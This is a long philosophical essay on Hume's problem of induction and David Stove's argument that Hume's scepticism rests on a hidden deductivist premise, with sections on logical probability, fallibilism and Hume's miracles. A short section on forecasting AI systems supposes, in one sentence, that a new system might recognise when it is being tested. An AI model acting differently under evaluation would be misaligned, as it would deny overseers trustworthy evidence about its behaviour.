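# The Problem of Induction, Stove's Critique of Hume, and Forecasts of New AI Systems

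## Inductive arguments, validity and degrees of support

The problem of induction is whether anything people have observed gives them reason to believe anything about what they have not observed. The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave the problem its best-known form in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), and his answer was no. He did not expect anyone to live by that answer. He thought people form expectations from experience by habit and could not stop if they tried, but he denied that they have a reason for doing so.

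In *Probability and Hume's inductive scepticism*, the Australian philosopher David Stove (1973) laid out Hume's argument premise by premise and argued that it depends on a false premise Hume never stated. The introduction, *Object and Plan of the Book*, presents this as a refutation of Hume's scepticism, not a justification of induction, and credits Hume with proving an important negative result on the way to a false conclusion. Both men's arguments are easier to follow if we separate several ideas that people ordinarily treat as one.

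### What makes an argument inductive

Hume's favourite example was fire. Here is a version of it, with two arguments of other kinds for comparison:

- All of the many flames observed in the past have been hot, so tomorrow's flames will be hot.
- All men are mortal and Socrates is a man, so Socrates is mortal.
- Ninety-nine per cent of men are mortal and Socrates is a man, so Socrates is mortal.

Only the flame argument is inductive. An inductive argument goes from premises about observed cases to a contingent conclusion about unobserved ones. A contingent proposition is one that could have been either true or false. "Tomorrow's flames will be hot" is contingent because a cold flame is conceivable, whereas "seven and five make twelve" is necessary because it could not have been false. The unobserved cases need not be in the future. A flame burning now in a house that nobody has entered is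 also unobserved.

Stove reaches this definition by elimination in the chapter *Its Structure and Content*, where he concludes that Hume was discussing arguments from observed instances of a property to unobserved instances of it. The arguments Hume discussed had contingent conclusions and contingent premises that reported observations. "This is an orange flame, so this is a flame" also fits that description, but Hume did not object to it. He also did not mean "this is a flame, so this is hot", which leaves out the record of past flames. Stove kept to this usage in his later work. *An Argument By Stove Against Inductive Scepticism*, a paper on his book *The Rationality of Induction*, describes the book's subject as inference from the observed to the unobserved.

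The argument "All men are mortal and Socrates is a man, so Socrates is mortal" is valid, which means that its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. Validity depends only on this link between premises and conclusion. "All men are immortal and Socrates is a man, so Socrates is immortal" is therefore also valid, though its first premise is false.

The argument from 99 per cent is invalid, because Socrates might belong to the other one per cent, but it is not inductive. Its premise covers men whom nobody has ever met, so it is not a report of observations. Stove calls such arguments Bernoullian, and in *Chiefly on Statements of Logical Probability* he uses one example to show how they differ from inductive arguments. If we start from a probability of 0.51 that a human birth is male and infer that close to 51 per cent of the many births in Australia between 1960 and 1970 were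 male, our inference is Bernoullian. If we start from the observed share of boys in those years and infer that the probability is 0.51, our inference is inductive.

Hume rarely uses the word "induction". He writes "probable arguments" for what modern philosophers call inductive arguments, "matters of fact" for contingent propositions, and "demonstrative arguments" for valid arguments from necessary premises. Stove thinks that Hume's names for arguments, including "probable", sort them into kinds without grading them. He finds good evidence for this later in the *Treatise*, where Hume moves the flame argument into a class he calls "proofs" shortly after concluding that nobody has any reason to accept it.

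### Why "inductive" does not mean "invalid"

Many philosophers now use "inductive" as the opposite of "valid". Stove blames this partly on Rudolf Carnap, who did the most to develop the modern theory of logical probability. According to *Chiefly on Statements of Logical Probability*, Carnap dropped the requirement that an inductive argument's premises report observations and made invalidity part of the word's meaning. On this usage, the 99 per cent argument counts as inductive, along with every other argument that falls short of proof.

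Stove objected to defining "inductive" as "invalid", partly because that would make the statement that all inductive arguments are invalid as empty as the statement that all bachelors are unmarried. He thought it was a substantial truth, which Hume had proved and educated people had resisted for most of two centuries.

His other reason bears directly on his case against Hume. In the older usage, the claim that no *invalid* argument gives any reason to believe its conclusion is different from the claim that no *inductive* argument does, because a person could reject every inference from past flames to future ones and still regard the 99 per cent figure as a reason to expect that Socrates will die. In Carnap's usage they are the same claim. *The Falsity of Its Deductivist Premiss* argues that the two are logically independent, and that Carnap's vocabulary helps to hide this. Stove argues that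 Hume reached his scepticism about induction by combining a true premise, that inductive arguments are invalid, with an unstated deductive standard, that invalid arguments give no reason to believe their conclusions. This diagnosis requires the standard and the sceptical conclusion to be different claims, because a critic can challenge the standard only if it does more than restate that conclusion.

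### Three questions about an inference

One can ask whether an inference is valid, whether its premises support its conclusion, and whether the method behind it usually leads to true conclusions. The answers to these three questions can differ.

Support, unlike validity, comes in degrees. Philosophers measure it by logical probability, written P(h | e), where h is the conclusion (or hypothesis) and e the premise (or evidence). *Chiefly on Statements of Logical Probability* explains it as the degree of belief that a completely rational person would have in h if they knew e and were influenced by nothing else. Its values run from 0 to 1, and a valid argument has the value 1. If e states that someone is about to throw a fair die, the probability that it will land on four is 1/6, and the probability that it will not is 5/6. The natural value for the 99 per cent argument is 0.99. Most people would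 call the probability for the flame argument "very high" but could not give a number. Much reasoning about evidence needs only comparisons, such as that one argument is stronger than another, or that new information makes no difference.

To say that a premise supports a conclusion is to make a comparison of this kind. The baseline is P(h | t), where t is a tautology, a statement like "it will rain or it will not" that conveys no information. The premise e supports h when P(h | e) is greater than P(h | t). The two probabilities are connected by the rule

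P(h | e) = P(h and e | t) / P(e | t).

The die illustrates the rule, provided that the background information always includes its fairness. Before the throw, the probability of a four is 1/6. Suppose someone then reports that the number was even, which had a probability of 1/2. The probability of a four rises to (1/6) ÷ (1/2), or 1/3. Evidence can therefore support a conclusion and still leave it more likely to be false than true, as the report does with "four".

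The rule gives a result only once someone supplies the numbers. Stove compares it to Pythagoras's theorem, which gives the length of one side of a triangle only after someone has measured the other two.

Stove distinguishes logical probability from factual probability, which is how likely an attribute is within a class of things, such as how likely a radium atom is to decay within a given period. People learn factual probabilities from experience. The success rate of a method of inference is naturally classed as a factual probability rather than a logical one, since it concerns how often the conclusions people reach by that method are true.

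One of Hume's own examples, which Stove adapts, shows that well-supported predictions can fail. Nearly all of the many ships observed leaving port have returned safely, and this is a ship leaving port, so it will return safely. The argument is invalid, but on any ordinary view its premises strongly support its conclusion. Suppose that war breaks out and submarines sink half of the ships that sail next year. Anyone who still reasons from the old record will be wrong half the time. Yet P(h | e) has not changed, because it depends only on the content of h and e, and e contains nothing about a war. A shipowner who has heard about the submarines has evidence beyond e. Predictions can also succeed without support, as when a gambler chooses horses by the colour of the jockey's silks and wins all season.

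Experience helps us judge P(h | e) only by supplying counterexamples. A single black swan shows that "all observed swans have been white, so all swans are white" is invalid, but not that the white swans gave no support. Beyond such counterexamples, Stove concedes, judgements of logical probability ultimately rest on intuition, and he adds that judgements of validity do too. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey had already objected to an earlier theory of this kind by the economist John Maynard Keynes. Ramsey wrote of the supposed relations between evidence and conclusion, "I do not perceive them", and suspected that other people did not either, since they agreed so little about particular cases. Stove replies in *The Falsity of Its Deductivist Premiss* that the objection is persuasive only if we consider exact numbers alone, and that people agree about an overwhelming number of comparisons.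 He is right about flames, dice and ships, but his reply is weaker where informed people disagree about the comparison itself, as they often do about a new technology.

### Empiricism, fallibilism and scepticism

Three theses about induction recur in the dispute, and a person can accept some of them without the others.

Empiricism, in Stove's sense, is the thesis that only propositions about the observed can be a reason to believe a contingent proposition about the unobserved. An engineer who wants to know whether a new bridge will carry its load may appeal to tests of the steel and the history of similar bridges. If empiricism is true, she may not appeal to scripture, inner conviction, or mathematics without measurements.

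Inductive fallibilism is the thesis that every inductive argument can have true premises and a false conclusion. In symbols, P(h | e) is less than 1 whenever the argument from e to h is inductive, and adding more observations to e never raises it to 1. The standard example is Newton's physics, which two centuries of observation supported before Einstein persuaded most competent judges that some of its generalisations were false. Until then, few people had taken that possibility seriously. In *Our Historical Debts to Hume's Argument for Scepticism*, Stove cites an 1876 manual of logic by Fowler, who could hardly conceive of scientists calling the best-established laws of mechanics merely highly probable.

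Fallibilism is compatible with great confidence in science. The philosopher of science John Norton, in his draft chapter *Inductive Fallibilism*, describes a succession of stages in which results have strong support, some prove false, and later work corrects them. A companion chapter, *Empiricism, Epistemology and the Gettier Problem* (2026), adds that this fallibility does not weaken the authority of well-supported science.

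Inductive scepticism is the much stronger thesis that the premises of an inductive argument are no reason at all to believe its conclusion. In symbols, P(h | e) = P(h | t), which means that the evidence does not change the conclusion's probability. On this view, a cook who has felt the heat of ten thousand flames has no more reason to expect heat from the next one than a person who has never seen fire.

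Stove accepts fallibilism and rejects scepticism without contradicting himself. For example, if P(h | t) were 0.5 and P(h | e) were 0.95, fallibilism would hold because P(h | e) is less than 1, and scepticism would fail because the two probabilities differ. In *The Truth and Importance of its Fallibilist Consequence*, he observes that Hume sometimes wrote as though the two theses were the same.

That chapter also explains why people who readily accept fallibilism still find it hard to feel that their inferences could fail. Everyone can see that "this fair die will not land on four" is probable but not certain. Hardly anyone thinks of the heat of the next flame that way, and Hume called such inferences "entirely free from doubt and uncertainty". Stove agrees that people feel this certainty. But the flame argument is invalid, like the die argument and unlike the syllogism about Socrates, so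 people who treat its conclusion as certain are slightly overconfident. The sceptic makes the much stronger claim that they are wrong to give the evidence any weight at all.

### Two forecasts about AI systems

People who forecast the development of AI often use arguments of the same form as the one about flames. One is that the measured abilities of successive AI systems have improved at a certain rate for several years, so they will go on improving at about that rate. Another is that earlier systems followed their instructions, so the next one will too. Stove did not discuss such forecasts, but his distinctions extend naturally to them, because both arguments have premises about observed systems and a contingent conclusion about systems that nobody has yet observed.

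Both arguments are therefore invalid if fallibilism is true. The flame argument is invalid too, so this is not a weakness particular to them. The important questions are how strongly the record supports the forecast and, separately, how often forecasts made in that way come true.

The novelty of the next system poses a difficulty peculiar to these forecasts. Everything unobserved is novel in one sense, because even tomorrow's flame will burn on a date on which no observed flame has burned. An AI system is novel in a stronger sense if it differs from every observed case in some respect that may matter. For example, its developers may have trained it with far more computation, or it may be able to recognise when someone is testing it.

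Keynes's notion of irrelevance, which Stove adopts, makes "matter" more exact. Let d be the proposition describing the difference. The difference is irrelevant to the forecast if P(h | e and d) = P(h | e), that is, if learning of it would leave a rational person's confidence unchanged. Nearly everyone judges the date irrelevant to whether a flame is hot. Few would judge, without looking further, that an AI system's ability to tell a test from ordinary use is irrelevant to a forecast about that system. The observed record contains neither a flame from tomorrow nor a system with the new feature, so the lack of a matching case cannot by itself explain why people trust one forecast more than the other. They rely on a judgement about which differences matter, and if Hume's argument that experience cannot justify expectations about the unobserved is sound, past observation gives them no reason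 for that judgement either.

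## Hume's argument that experience cannot justify expectations about the unobserved

Hume published his argument about induction three times. He first presented it in *Of the inference from the impression to the idea*, a section of the *Treatise*, having come to it while looking for the necessary connection that people suppose holds between a cause and its effect. The shortest version is in *An Abstract of a Book lately Published* (1740), an anonymous pamphlet in which he advertised the *Treatise* and called himself "our author". The fullest is in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, the fourth section of *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748).

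The Hume scholar Millican, in *Hume's Sceptical Doubts concerning Induction*, considers the *Enquiry* version of the argument much better than the *Treatise* version. He points out that in the *Treatise* Hume mixes the argument with his analysis of causation and dwells on mental processes rather than on how propositions support each other. Hume also leaves out some steps there, which he supplied in the *Enquiry* in 1748.

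### What Hume meant by "demonstrative" and "probable"

Hume begins his argument in the *Enquiry* by dividing everything people can reason about into relations of ideas and matters of fact. "Three times five is equal to the half of thirty" expresses a relation of ideas, and we can discover its truth by thinking. "The sun will rise tomorrow" states a matter of fact, which can be denied without contradiction. Hume had drawn a similar line in *Of knowledge and probability*, a part of the *Treatise*, between relations that depend only on the ideas compared, such as the equality of a triangle's angles to two right angles, and relations that can change while the ideas stay the same, such as distance.

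Each half of the division has its own kind of reasoning, which Hume calls demonstrative and probable, words that modern readers easily misunderstand. Millican traces them to the English philosopher John Locke, who pictured an argument as a chain of steps from premise to conclusion. An argument is demonstrative if we can see immediately and with certainty that each step follows, and probable if the steps are less than certain. The distinction does not depend on logical form. Millican's example is "Mars is red and round, so some round thing is coloured", where the conclusion follows with certainty because of what "red" means. He thinks Hume meant by "demonstrative" roughly what logicians now mean by "valid", which would make this argument demonstrative. It would not be demonstrative on Stove's narrower reading, which also requires necessary premises, because Mars might have been green.

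Hume here calls every inductive argument "probable", however strong it is, and has no calculation in mind. He sometimes says "moral" instead, which in this use has nothing to do with ethics. In *Of Miracles*, a later section of the *Enquiry*, he reserves "probability" for cases in which past experience was mixed and calls evidence from uniform experience "proof". In that narrower sense, it is "more than probable" that all men must die. When he argues that no probable argument can justify trust in experience, he means the wide sense, so his argument applies to the strongest evidence from experience as well as the weakest.

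### The steps of the argument

Hume did not number his steps. In order, they are:

1. Only by way of cause and effect can we infer anything beyond what we perceive or remember.
2. Without past experience, nothing we perceive in an object reveals its causes or effects.
3. So every inference to the unobserved rests on experience.
4. Every inference from experience supposes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones.
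5. No demonstrative argument can establish this resemblance, because we can conceive of a change in the course of nature.
6. No probable argument can establish it without going in a circle, because every probable argument supposes it.
7. Every argument is either demonstrative or probable.
8. So no argument can establish the resemblance that every inference to the unobserved supposes.

The claim that unobserved cases are like observed ones is the resemblance thesis, which many philosophers call the uniformity of nature.

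### What Adam could not have known

Hume supports step 1 with examples. A man believes that his friend is in France because he has had a letter from him. Someone who finds a watch on a desert island concludes that people were once there. In both cases, a causal connection links the observed fact to the inferred one. These examples do not prove that every inference to the unobserved relies on a causal connection. A birdwatcher may expect the next swan to be white without any opinion about what makes swans white. But she is still relying on the swans she has seen, so step 3 could be true even if step 1 is false.

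For the second step, Hume imagines Adam, newly created, with perfect powers of reason and no experience. However closely Adam looked at water, he would not discover that it could drown him. Hume says that such knowledge is never "à priori", and Millican explains that Hume usually means something weaker by this term than later philosophers do. Adam may use what he perceives in the object in front of him, but he has no memory of how similar objects behaved.

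Most people readily admit that, without experience, they could not have predicted the explosion of gunpowder or the pull of a magnet. They are less ready to admit this about the collision of two billiard balls, because they have seen such things since infancy. Hume replies that the motion of the second ball is a separate event from the motion of the first. Both balls might stop dead, or the first might bounce straight back or fly off in another direction. Someone who had never seen a collision, such as the newly created Adam, would have no ground for preferring one of these outcomes to another.

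This last point is more prominent in the *Enquiry* than in the *Treatise*, where Hume mostly argues that we can separate the idea of a cause from the idea of its effect. That separation lets Adam conceive of the second ball staying still, so he cannot be certain that it will move. The point about arbitrariness is much stronger, because if every outcome looks equally arbitrary to Adam, he has no ground for even a slight expectation that the ball will move.

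Hume argues that even in applied mathematics, engineers can calculate an effect before they see it only by using a law learned from experience. Geometry helps an engineer work out how a small force can raise a great weight, but only after someone has discovered by observation how the force of a moving body depends on its mass and velocity.

### What inference from experience supposes

Hume words the resemblance thesis in several ways. The *Treatise* version is that the course of nature "continues always uniformly the same". The *Enquiry* version is that the future resembles the past and that similar effects follow from causes that appear similar. The *Treatise* version is broader because it covers any unobserved case, including past ones.

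Hume knew that these statements are too strong if taken literally. He remarks that nothing is so alike as eggs, yet nobody expects them all to taste the same. He also knew that a week in December sometimes has better weather than a week in June. In *Of Miracles* he offers, alongside the general maxim, a milder one that what we have found to be most usual is always most probable. Replacing the strict thesis with this one would not rescue induction from his argument, because we can conceive of the usual becoming rare tomorrow, and if we appeal to the maxim's past success, we again infer the unobserved from the observed.

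Hume's use of "supposes" is harder to interpret. He seems to mean that an inference would have no support if the thesis were in doubt. He cannot mean that people consciously assume the thesis as a premise, because he says that infants and animals learn from experience too. Hume writes that if there were "any suspicion" that the past might be no rule for the future, all experience would become useless. On the ordinary view of evidence, that is an overstatement. A sailor who thought there was one chance in a hundred that the tides would change their pattern tomorrow could still use the tide table, with a little less confidence. Stove's case against Hume depends largely on this step.

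### Why conceivability matters

Hume describes a body that falls from the clouds and resembles snow in every respect except that it tastes of salt or feels like fire, and trees that flourish in December and decay in June. We can clearly conceive of both. A demonstration shows that the opposite of its conclusion involves a contradiction, and Hume holds that nobody can clearly conceive of a contradiction. So no demonstration can rule out snow that feels like fire, or establish that nature will go on as before.

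One objection is that people seem able to conceive of impossible things. Before Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's last theorem in the 1990s, anyone could imagine a mathematician announcing a counterexample, although none was possible. Hume could reply that someone imagining this has no particular numbers in mind and so does not clearly conceive of the counterexample itself, whereas we can clearly conceive of snow that tastes of salt. His argument also requires only that we can describe, without contradiction, a world that matches every observation up to tonight and differs tomorrow, even if conceivability is not a reliable guide to possibility in every case.

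Another objection is that snow has a nature, so anything that burned the hand would not be snow. Hume's wording allows for this, since he speaks of an object "seemingly like those which we have experienced". Even if real snow must be cold, nothing guarantees that the next white flake is real snow.

This step does not depend on what "demonstrative" means. A changed tomorrow is consistent with the whole record of the past, so the thesis is neither a necessary truth nor entailed by that record. An inductive fallibilist can accept this step and still be very confident that tomorrow's snow will be cold.

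### Where the circle arises

Since demonstration fails, the obvious alternative is to argue from experience that because fires have burned and stones have fallen in the same way every day so far, they will do so tomorrow. Even if the premise is true, it covers only observed days, and tomorrow is not one of them. The conclusion follows only if we assume that an unobserved day will resemble the observed ones, which is what we set out to show.

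The argument is therefore circular in its step from premise to conclusion. None of the premises states the resemblance thesis, and someone who doubts the thesis could accept them all but would reject the inference.

In the *Treatise*, Hume describes the circle in terms of causes. Probable reasoning comes from our presumption that unobserved things resemble observed ones, so the presumption cannot come from probable reasoning, because nothing can be both the cause and the effect of the same thing. In the *Enquiry*, he makes the more familiar complaint about justification, that arguing for the resemblance from experience takes for granted "the very point in question". The causal version is about how we came to presume the resemblance, so someone could still find a good argument for it afterwards, whereas the *Enquiry* version is an objection to any such argument from experience.

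The charge of circularity depends on the word "every" in step 4. If even one probable argument supported the resemblance thesis without presupposing it, that argument would not be circular. Circularity shows that an argument from experience cannot help a person who doubts all arguments from experience, but the thesis may still be true. Some later philosophers have defended such circular arguments.

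### Bread and "secret powers"

People who feel they understand why things behave as they do may think they can avoid the circle. They might say that bread has always nourished us because it has the power to nourish, and that this loaf has that power too because it is bread.

Hume grants for the sake of argument that there are such powers. We perceive the colour, weight and consistency of bread, but not whatever makes it nourishing, which is why he calls the power "secret". We know from past meals that those loaves had the power when we ate them, but we perceive only a similar colour and consistency in the new loaf. Inferring a similar power from a similar appearance is again an inference from the observed to the unobserved, and appealing to powers does not justify it.

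In the *Treatise*, Hume considers a further reply from the objector, that in our experience things that look alike have had similar powers and objects have kept the powers they had. Hume asks why we should extend this experience beyond the cases it covers. Any answer that also appeals to past experience will raise the same question, without end.

Modern chemistry has made many of these powers less secret. A chemist can test a loaf for starch and protein, and can detect a tasteless poison in one that looks wholesome. This improves on judging bread by its colour, because two things that look alike may already differ inside, and further observation can discover the difference. But the chemist knows only from experience that starch nourishes people, and has not yet observed whether it will do so tomorrow. Hume anticipated this sort of progress, and wrote that the best natural science "only staves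 off our ignorance a little longer".

### Whether the division leaves anything out

According to step 7, there is no third kind of argument. In the *Enquiry* Hume also denies that we could know the resemblance without argument, because the senses do not reveal it and its connection with past experience is not self-evident. Millican finds a major gap even in this fuller list, because Hume never considers whether mathematical reasoning about probabilities, from principles known without experience, could justify induction. Millican thinks the prospect highly questionable, but Williams and Stove later attempted something close to it. Hume probably overlooked it because he assumed, as he says in the *Abstract*, that any inference we could draw merely by comparing ideas would be a demonstration.

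Hume admitted that his list might be incomplete. He replied that a child who has burned a finger on a candle keeps away from candles, and that any reasoning behind this must be simple enough for an infant to follow. A philosopher who produces an "intricate or profound argument" has therefore in effect conceded that the child did not use it. This is persuasive about how children come to expect pain from flames, but much less persuasive as evidence that no good argument exists. A shopper may guess the total of a bill correctly and only later add up the figures, and the addition justifies the total even though it played no part in the guess.

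In the *Enquiry*, Hume concludes that our inferences from experience "are not founded on reasoning, or any process of the understanding". He allows that we may "justly" infer the future from the past, and denies only that we do so by a chain of reasoning. In the *Abstract* he writes more bluntly that we "can give no reason" for extending our past experience to the future. Scholars still disagree about whether he was denying that these inferences are justified or only explaining where they come from.

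### Custom

Hume attributes our expectations to custom or habit rather than reasoning in *Sceptical Solution of these Doubts*, the fifth section of the *Enquiry*. After we have often seen flame together with heat, seeing a flame makes us expect heat. We do not choose this expectation, which Hume calls "a species of natural instincts", any more than we choose to feel love for someone who has been kind to us. In his account, believing that there will be heat means conceiving of it more steadily and forcefully than when we merely imagine it.

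Hume's main evidence is that repetition changes what we expect. A geometer who has studied one circle draws the same conclusions as one who has surveyed every circle in the universe. But nobody who had seen only one body move after being struck would conclude that all bodies do, although people draw that conclusion after a thousand similar cases. Hume thinks reason could not account for the change, since each of the thousand cases is just like the first.

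This argument assumes that all reasoning works like geometry. One head is little evidence that a coin is biased, but a thousand in a row are good evidence, and a statistician can explain why without mentioning habit. Repetition is not always necessary either, since the child in Hume's own example learns to avoid flames after being burned by one candle.

Hume thinks custom is at least a useful guide. He observes "a kind of pre-established harmony" between our expectations and the course of nature, and adds that forming such expectations is so necessary that it is better left to instinct than to reason, which is slow, often mistaken and absent in infancy. But this harmony is a record of past success, so by his own argument it cannot show that our habits will go on matching the world.

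### Hume's own use of induction

Hume writes, "As an agent, I am quite satisfied in the point," and says that only a fool or a madman would dispute the authority of experience. He also thought that some people use experience better than others.

Hume gives eight rules for identifying causes in the section of the *Treatise* titled "Rules by which to judge of causes and effects". A cause must be next to its effect in space and time, come before it, and always go with it. The same cause always has the same effect. When different things have the same effect, we should look for what they share, and when similar things have different effects, we should look for how they differ. If an effect grows and shrinks with its cause, we may treat each part of the cause as producing part of the effect. If something exists for a while without producing the effect, it cannot be the whole cause.

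The rule that the same cause always has the same effect partly explains how we can learn from one case. Hume says that once a clear experiment has shown us the cause of something, we immediately extend the result to everything of the same kind. He adds that we derive this rule from experience, so it cannot give induction the independent support he had failed to find. Mattey's *Notes on Hume's Treatise* identifies the eight rules with those that Hume had earlier called typical of wise people, in contrast to the hasty generalisations of "the vulgar".

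Hume qualified the rule about causes and effects that increase together by warning that a few experiments within one range do not entitle us to assume that the proportion continues outside it. For example, moderate warmth is pleasant, and the pleasure fades as the warmth does, but heat beyond a certain point brings pain.

Hume relies on induction most openly in his treatment of miracles, where he writes that a wise man "proportions his belief to the evidence". He says that a hundred cases on one side and fifty on the other leave us doubtful, but a hundred against one give us fairly strong assurance. He measures the strength of the evidence by subtracting the smaller number from the larger. This is too crude, because it treats a hundred against fifty as equal to fifty against none, although Hume himself considers uniform experience better evidence.

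Hume defines a miracle as a violation of a law of nature. The uniform experience that established the law also counts against any report of a miracle. He concludes that we should believe the report only if its falsehood would be more miraculous than the event. If someone claims to have seen a dead man come back to life, we have to ask whether it is more likely that the witness is lying or mistaken than that the man came back to life.

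Hume applies a similar standard to events that are merely strange. An Indian prince who had always lived in a warm country refused to believe the first reports of frost. Hume says that he "reasoned justly", even though the reports were true. Water does not thicken gradually as it cools, so nothing the prince had seen would have led him to expect it to harden suddenly. But he had no experience of water in a cold climate, so the reports did not contradict his experience, although they did not conform to it either. Hume says in a note that the people of Sumatra, who had also never seen a Russian winter, could not reasonably be certain what water would do in one. Putting something into conditions in which nobody has observed it is a new experiment, and its outcome is "always uncertain".

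Hume's praise of the prince's reasoning seems to conflict with inductive scepticism. If observed cases are no reason to believe anything about unobserved ones, a lifetime of seeing only liquid water gave the prince no reason to doubt the travellers. Either "justly" means only that he followed custom with the care Hume's rules require, or the argument from Adam and the billiard balls does not establish inductive scepticism.

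## Stove's claim that a deductive standard defeats Hume's empiricism

Stove agreed with Hume that inductive arguments are invalid and that nothing we could learn by reasoning or observation would make them valid, but he denied that inductive scepticism follows. He thought Hume reached it by tacitly assuming that premises give a reason to believe a conclusion only if they prove it, or would prove it with an acceptable further premise. Stove called this assumption deductivism and thought it false. He argued that an empiricist who accepts both deductivism and the invalidity of induction has no reason to believe anything contingent about the unobserved.

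Stove (1927–1994) studied philosophy at Sydney, taught there from 1960 and became an associate professor in 1974, according to the University of Sydney's archival entry *Stove, David Charles*. In *David Stove (1927-1994), Sydney philosopher and master of argument*, Franklin (2021) writes that evaluating arguments was the centre of Stove's professional life and that opposing deductivism was a central theme of his philosophy. Franklin is Stove's literary executor and writes sympathetically.

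Stove published an article called "Deductivism" in 1970, gave the full diagnosis in his 1973 book, and revised it in *Popper and After* (1982). On the web page *David Stove*, Franklin says the mistake Stove attacks in both books is the belief that all logic is deductive. Stove's own statements of the mistake are more exact, and they differ between the two books.

### The argument in symbols

Hume surely meant his argument for scepticism to be valid. Stove relies on this in Chapter 3, *Its Suppressed Premisses*, where he looks for places where Hume's conclusions go beyond his stated premises and supplies the missing premises. One of these, that no contingent proposition follows from necessary truths, is uncontroversial. Hume must be assuming it, because he moves directly from the claim that the resemblance thesis is contingent to the claim that nobody can demonstrate that thesis. He also often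 asserts the premise elsewhere.

Stove thinks the premises show at most that the argument from past flames to future ones is invalid, and that it stays invalid however many observations we add. But Hume concluded that past flames give us no reason to expect heat from future ones. To reach that conclusion, he needed the premise that all invalid arguments are unreasonable, which is the 1973 version of deductivism.

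Stove found some confirmation in what Hume says about people without experience. Hume argues that we can conceive of a flame without heat. This shows only that the inference "this is a flame, so this is hot" is invalid, yet Hume concludes that the newly created Adam would have no reason to expect heat. Hume therefore seems to rely on the same unstated premise, deductivism, in this argument. The confirmation is weaker for the *Enquiry*, where Hume's point about arbitrary outcomes gives him a ground for that conclusion that does not depend on deductivism.

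In Chapter 4, *Its Further Interpretation and Generalization*, Stove uses this comparison to put "unreasonable" into symbols. As before, t is a statement that conveys no information. Hume thinks, and expects everyone to agree, that to a person without experience a flame is no more reason to expect heat than no information at all:

P(this is hot | this is a flame) = P(this is hot | t).

Hume then reaches the same verdict about the argument that includes the record of past flames. On his view, the record leaves the probability where it was for Adam:

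P(this is hot | this is a flame, and all observed flames were hot) = P(this is hot | t).

Stove generalises from this case to all inductive arguments:

- Inductive fallibilism: if the argument from e to h is inductive, P(h | e) < 1, whatever further observations we add to e.
- Deductivism: if the argument from e to h is invalid, P(h | e) = P(h | t).
- Inductive scepticism: if the argument from e to h is inductive, P(h | e) = P(h | t).

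Anyone who accepts both fallibilism and deductivism must accept scepticism, because under fallibilism every inductive argument is invalid, and under deductivism an invalid argument gives no reason to believe its conclusion. Suppose that, without any evidence, the probability that the next flame will be hot were 0.5. For a deductivist, it would still be 0.5 after ten thousand hot flames. By the same standard, a person who holds 999 of the 1,000 tickets in a fair lottery has no reason to expect to win.

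The equation for deductivism is stricter than the verbal statement it represents. Evidence that contradicts a conclusion does not entail it, so the equation implies that such evidence leaves the conclusion's probability unchanged, when in fact it reduces the probability to zero. Replacing "equal to" with "no greater than" avoids this problem, and it still follows that the premises of an inductive argument are no reason to believe its conclusion.

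Stove points out in *The Falsity of Its Deductivist Premiss* that the equation does not imply that all invalid arguments are equally bad. For example, "Bob is tall" supports neither "Ann is rich" nor "Ann is rich and left-handed", but "Ann is rich" is more probable because it claims less. A deductivist can accept this, since he denies only that Bob's height, or any other evidence short of proof, could make either conclusion more probable than it already was.

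Stove also insists that Hume's scepticism is not a prediction that people who reason from experience will nearly always be wrong. Hume's premises are about which arguments are valid and which propositions are contingent, and no contingent claim about the world follows from premises of that kind. Besides, if scepticism were a generalisation about the world, Hume would have had to say that nobody has any reason to believe it.

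### Invalid arguments that we can repair

In 1982 Stove used an example to show that the invalidity of an argument may be unimportant. Two people are looking at a bird on a post, and one of them says, "That is no raven, since all ravens are black." His argument is invalid because he has not mentioned the bird's colour. Adding that the bird is not black would make the argument valid, but nobody would call him unreasonable for leaving this out, since both people can see it.

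We can make any argument valid by adding its conclusion as a premise, or by adding a contradiction, from which everything follows. But neither addition could be any part of a reason to believe the conclusion. Stove therefore asks which additions could be part of such a reason, and he finds Hume's answer in two assumptions that he considers central to Hume's philosophy.

Hume pictured a reason as a chain of inferences that leads from one proposition to another. However good the inferences are, they cannot help us unless we begin from something we already know. Otherwise, Hume wrote, the chain "would have nothing to support it". He also assumed that the only propositions we can know or reasonably believe without inferring them from others are necessary truths and reports of what we have observed.

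Neither a necessary truth nor a further observation can repair an inductive argument. A necessary truth adds no information, so adding one to an invalid argument leaves it invalid. Stove compares this to loading a boat with weightless ballast. A further observation adds information, but only about the observed, so the argument remains inductive and invalid.

Here is the 1982 reconstruction in ordinary words:

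1. Every inductive argument is invalid, and the least we could add to make it valid is a resemblance thesis.
2. A resemblance thesis is a contingent proposition about the unobserved.
3. No contingent proposition follows from necessary truths.
4. So a resemblance thesis does not follow from necessary truths, and it follows from observations only if we add a resemblance thesis to them.
5. Only necessary truths and reports of observation can be known or reasonably believed without inference.
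6. Nothing can be part of a reason unless we can know or reasonably believe it without inference.
7. So nothing that would make an inductive argument valid can be any part of a reason to believe its conclusion.
8. *Unstated:* premises are a reason to believe a conclusion only if the argument is valid, or if adding a necessary truth or a report of observation would make it valid.
9. So the premises of an inductive argument are no reason to believe its conclusion.
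10. Only propositions about the observed can be a reason to believe a contingent proposition about the unobserved.
11. So there is no reason to believe any contingent proposition about the unobserved.

Stove calls line 7 the incurable invalidity of induction. Line 8 is the 1982 version of deductivism, line 9 is inductive scepticism, and line 10 is empiricism. We can call line 11 scepticism about the unobserved, which is broader than inductive scepticism because it rules out reasons from every source, not just experience.

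Hume also argued for empiricism, although most of his readers already accepted it. His usual argument was that necessary truths are no reason to believe anything contingent. Stove remarks that this is like concluding that the gardener committed the murder because the butler did not. Hume's argument works only if experience is the one remaining candidate, and lines 5 and 6 exclude the others.

### The gap in the argument

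Line 7 is about what we might add to the record of past flames, and it implies that no acceptable addition would turn the record into a proof that tomorrow's flames will be hot. Line 9 is about the record itself. One can accept, as Stove did, that the record will never amount to a proof and still think it a good reason to expect heat. Line 9 therefore does not follow from line 7, and Hume needed line 8 to reach it.

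Stove (1965) argues in *Hume, probability, and induction* that Hume never considered whether an argument could be incurably invalid and still reasonable. On Stove's reading, Hume asked what could make inductive arguments valid, found nothing acceptable that could, and moved directly to scepticism. Some leading philosophers and historians had credited Hume with proving that inductive arguments cannot even be probable, but Stove thought they had misread Hume's word "probable" as a rating of an argument's strength.

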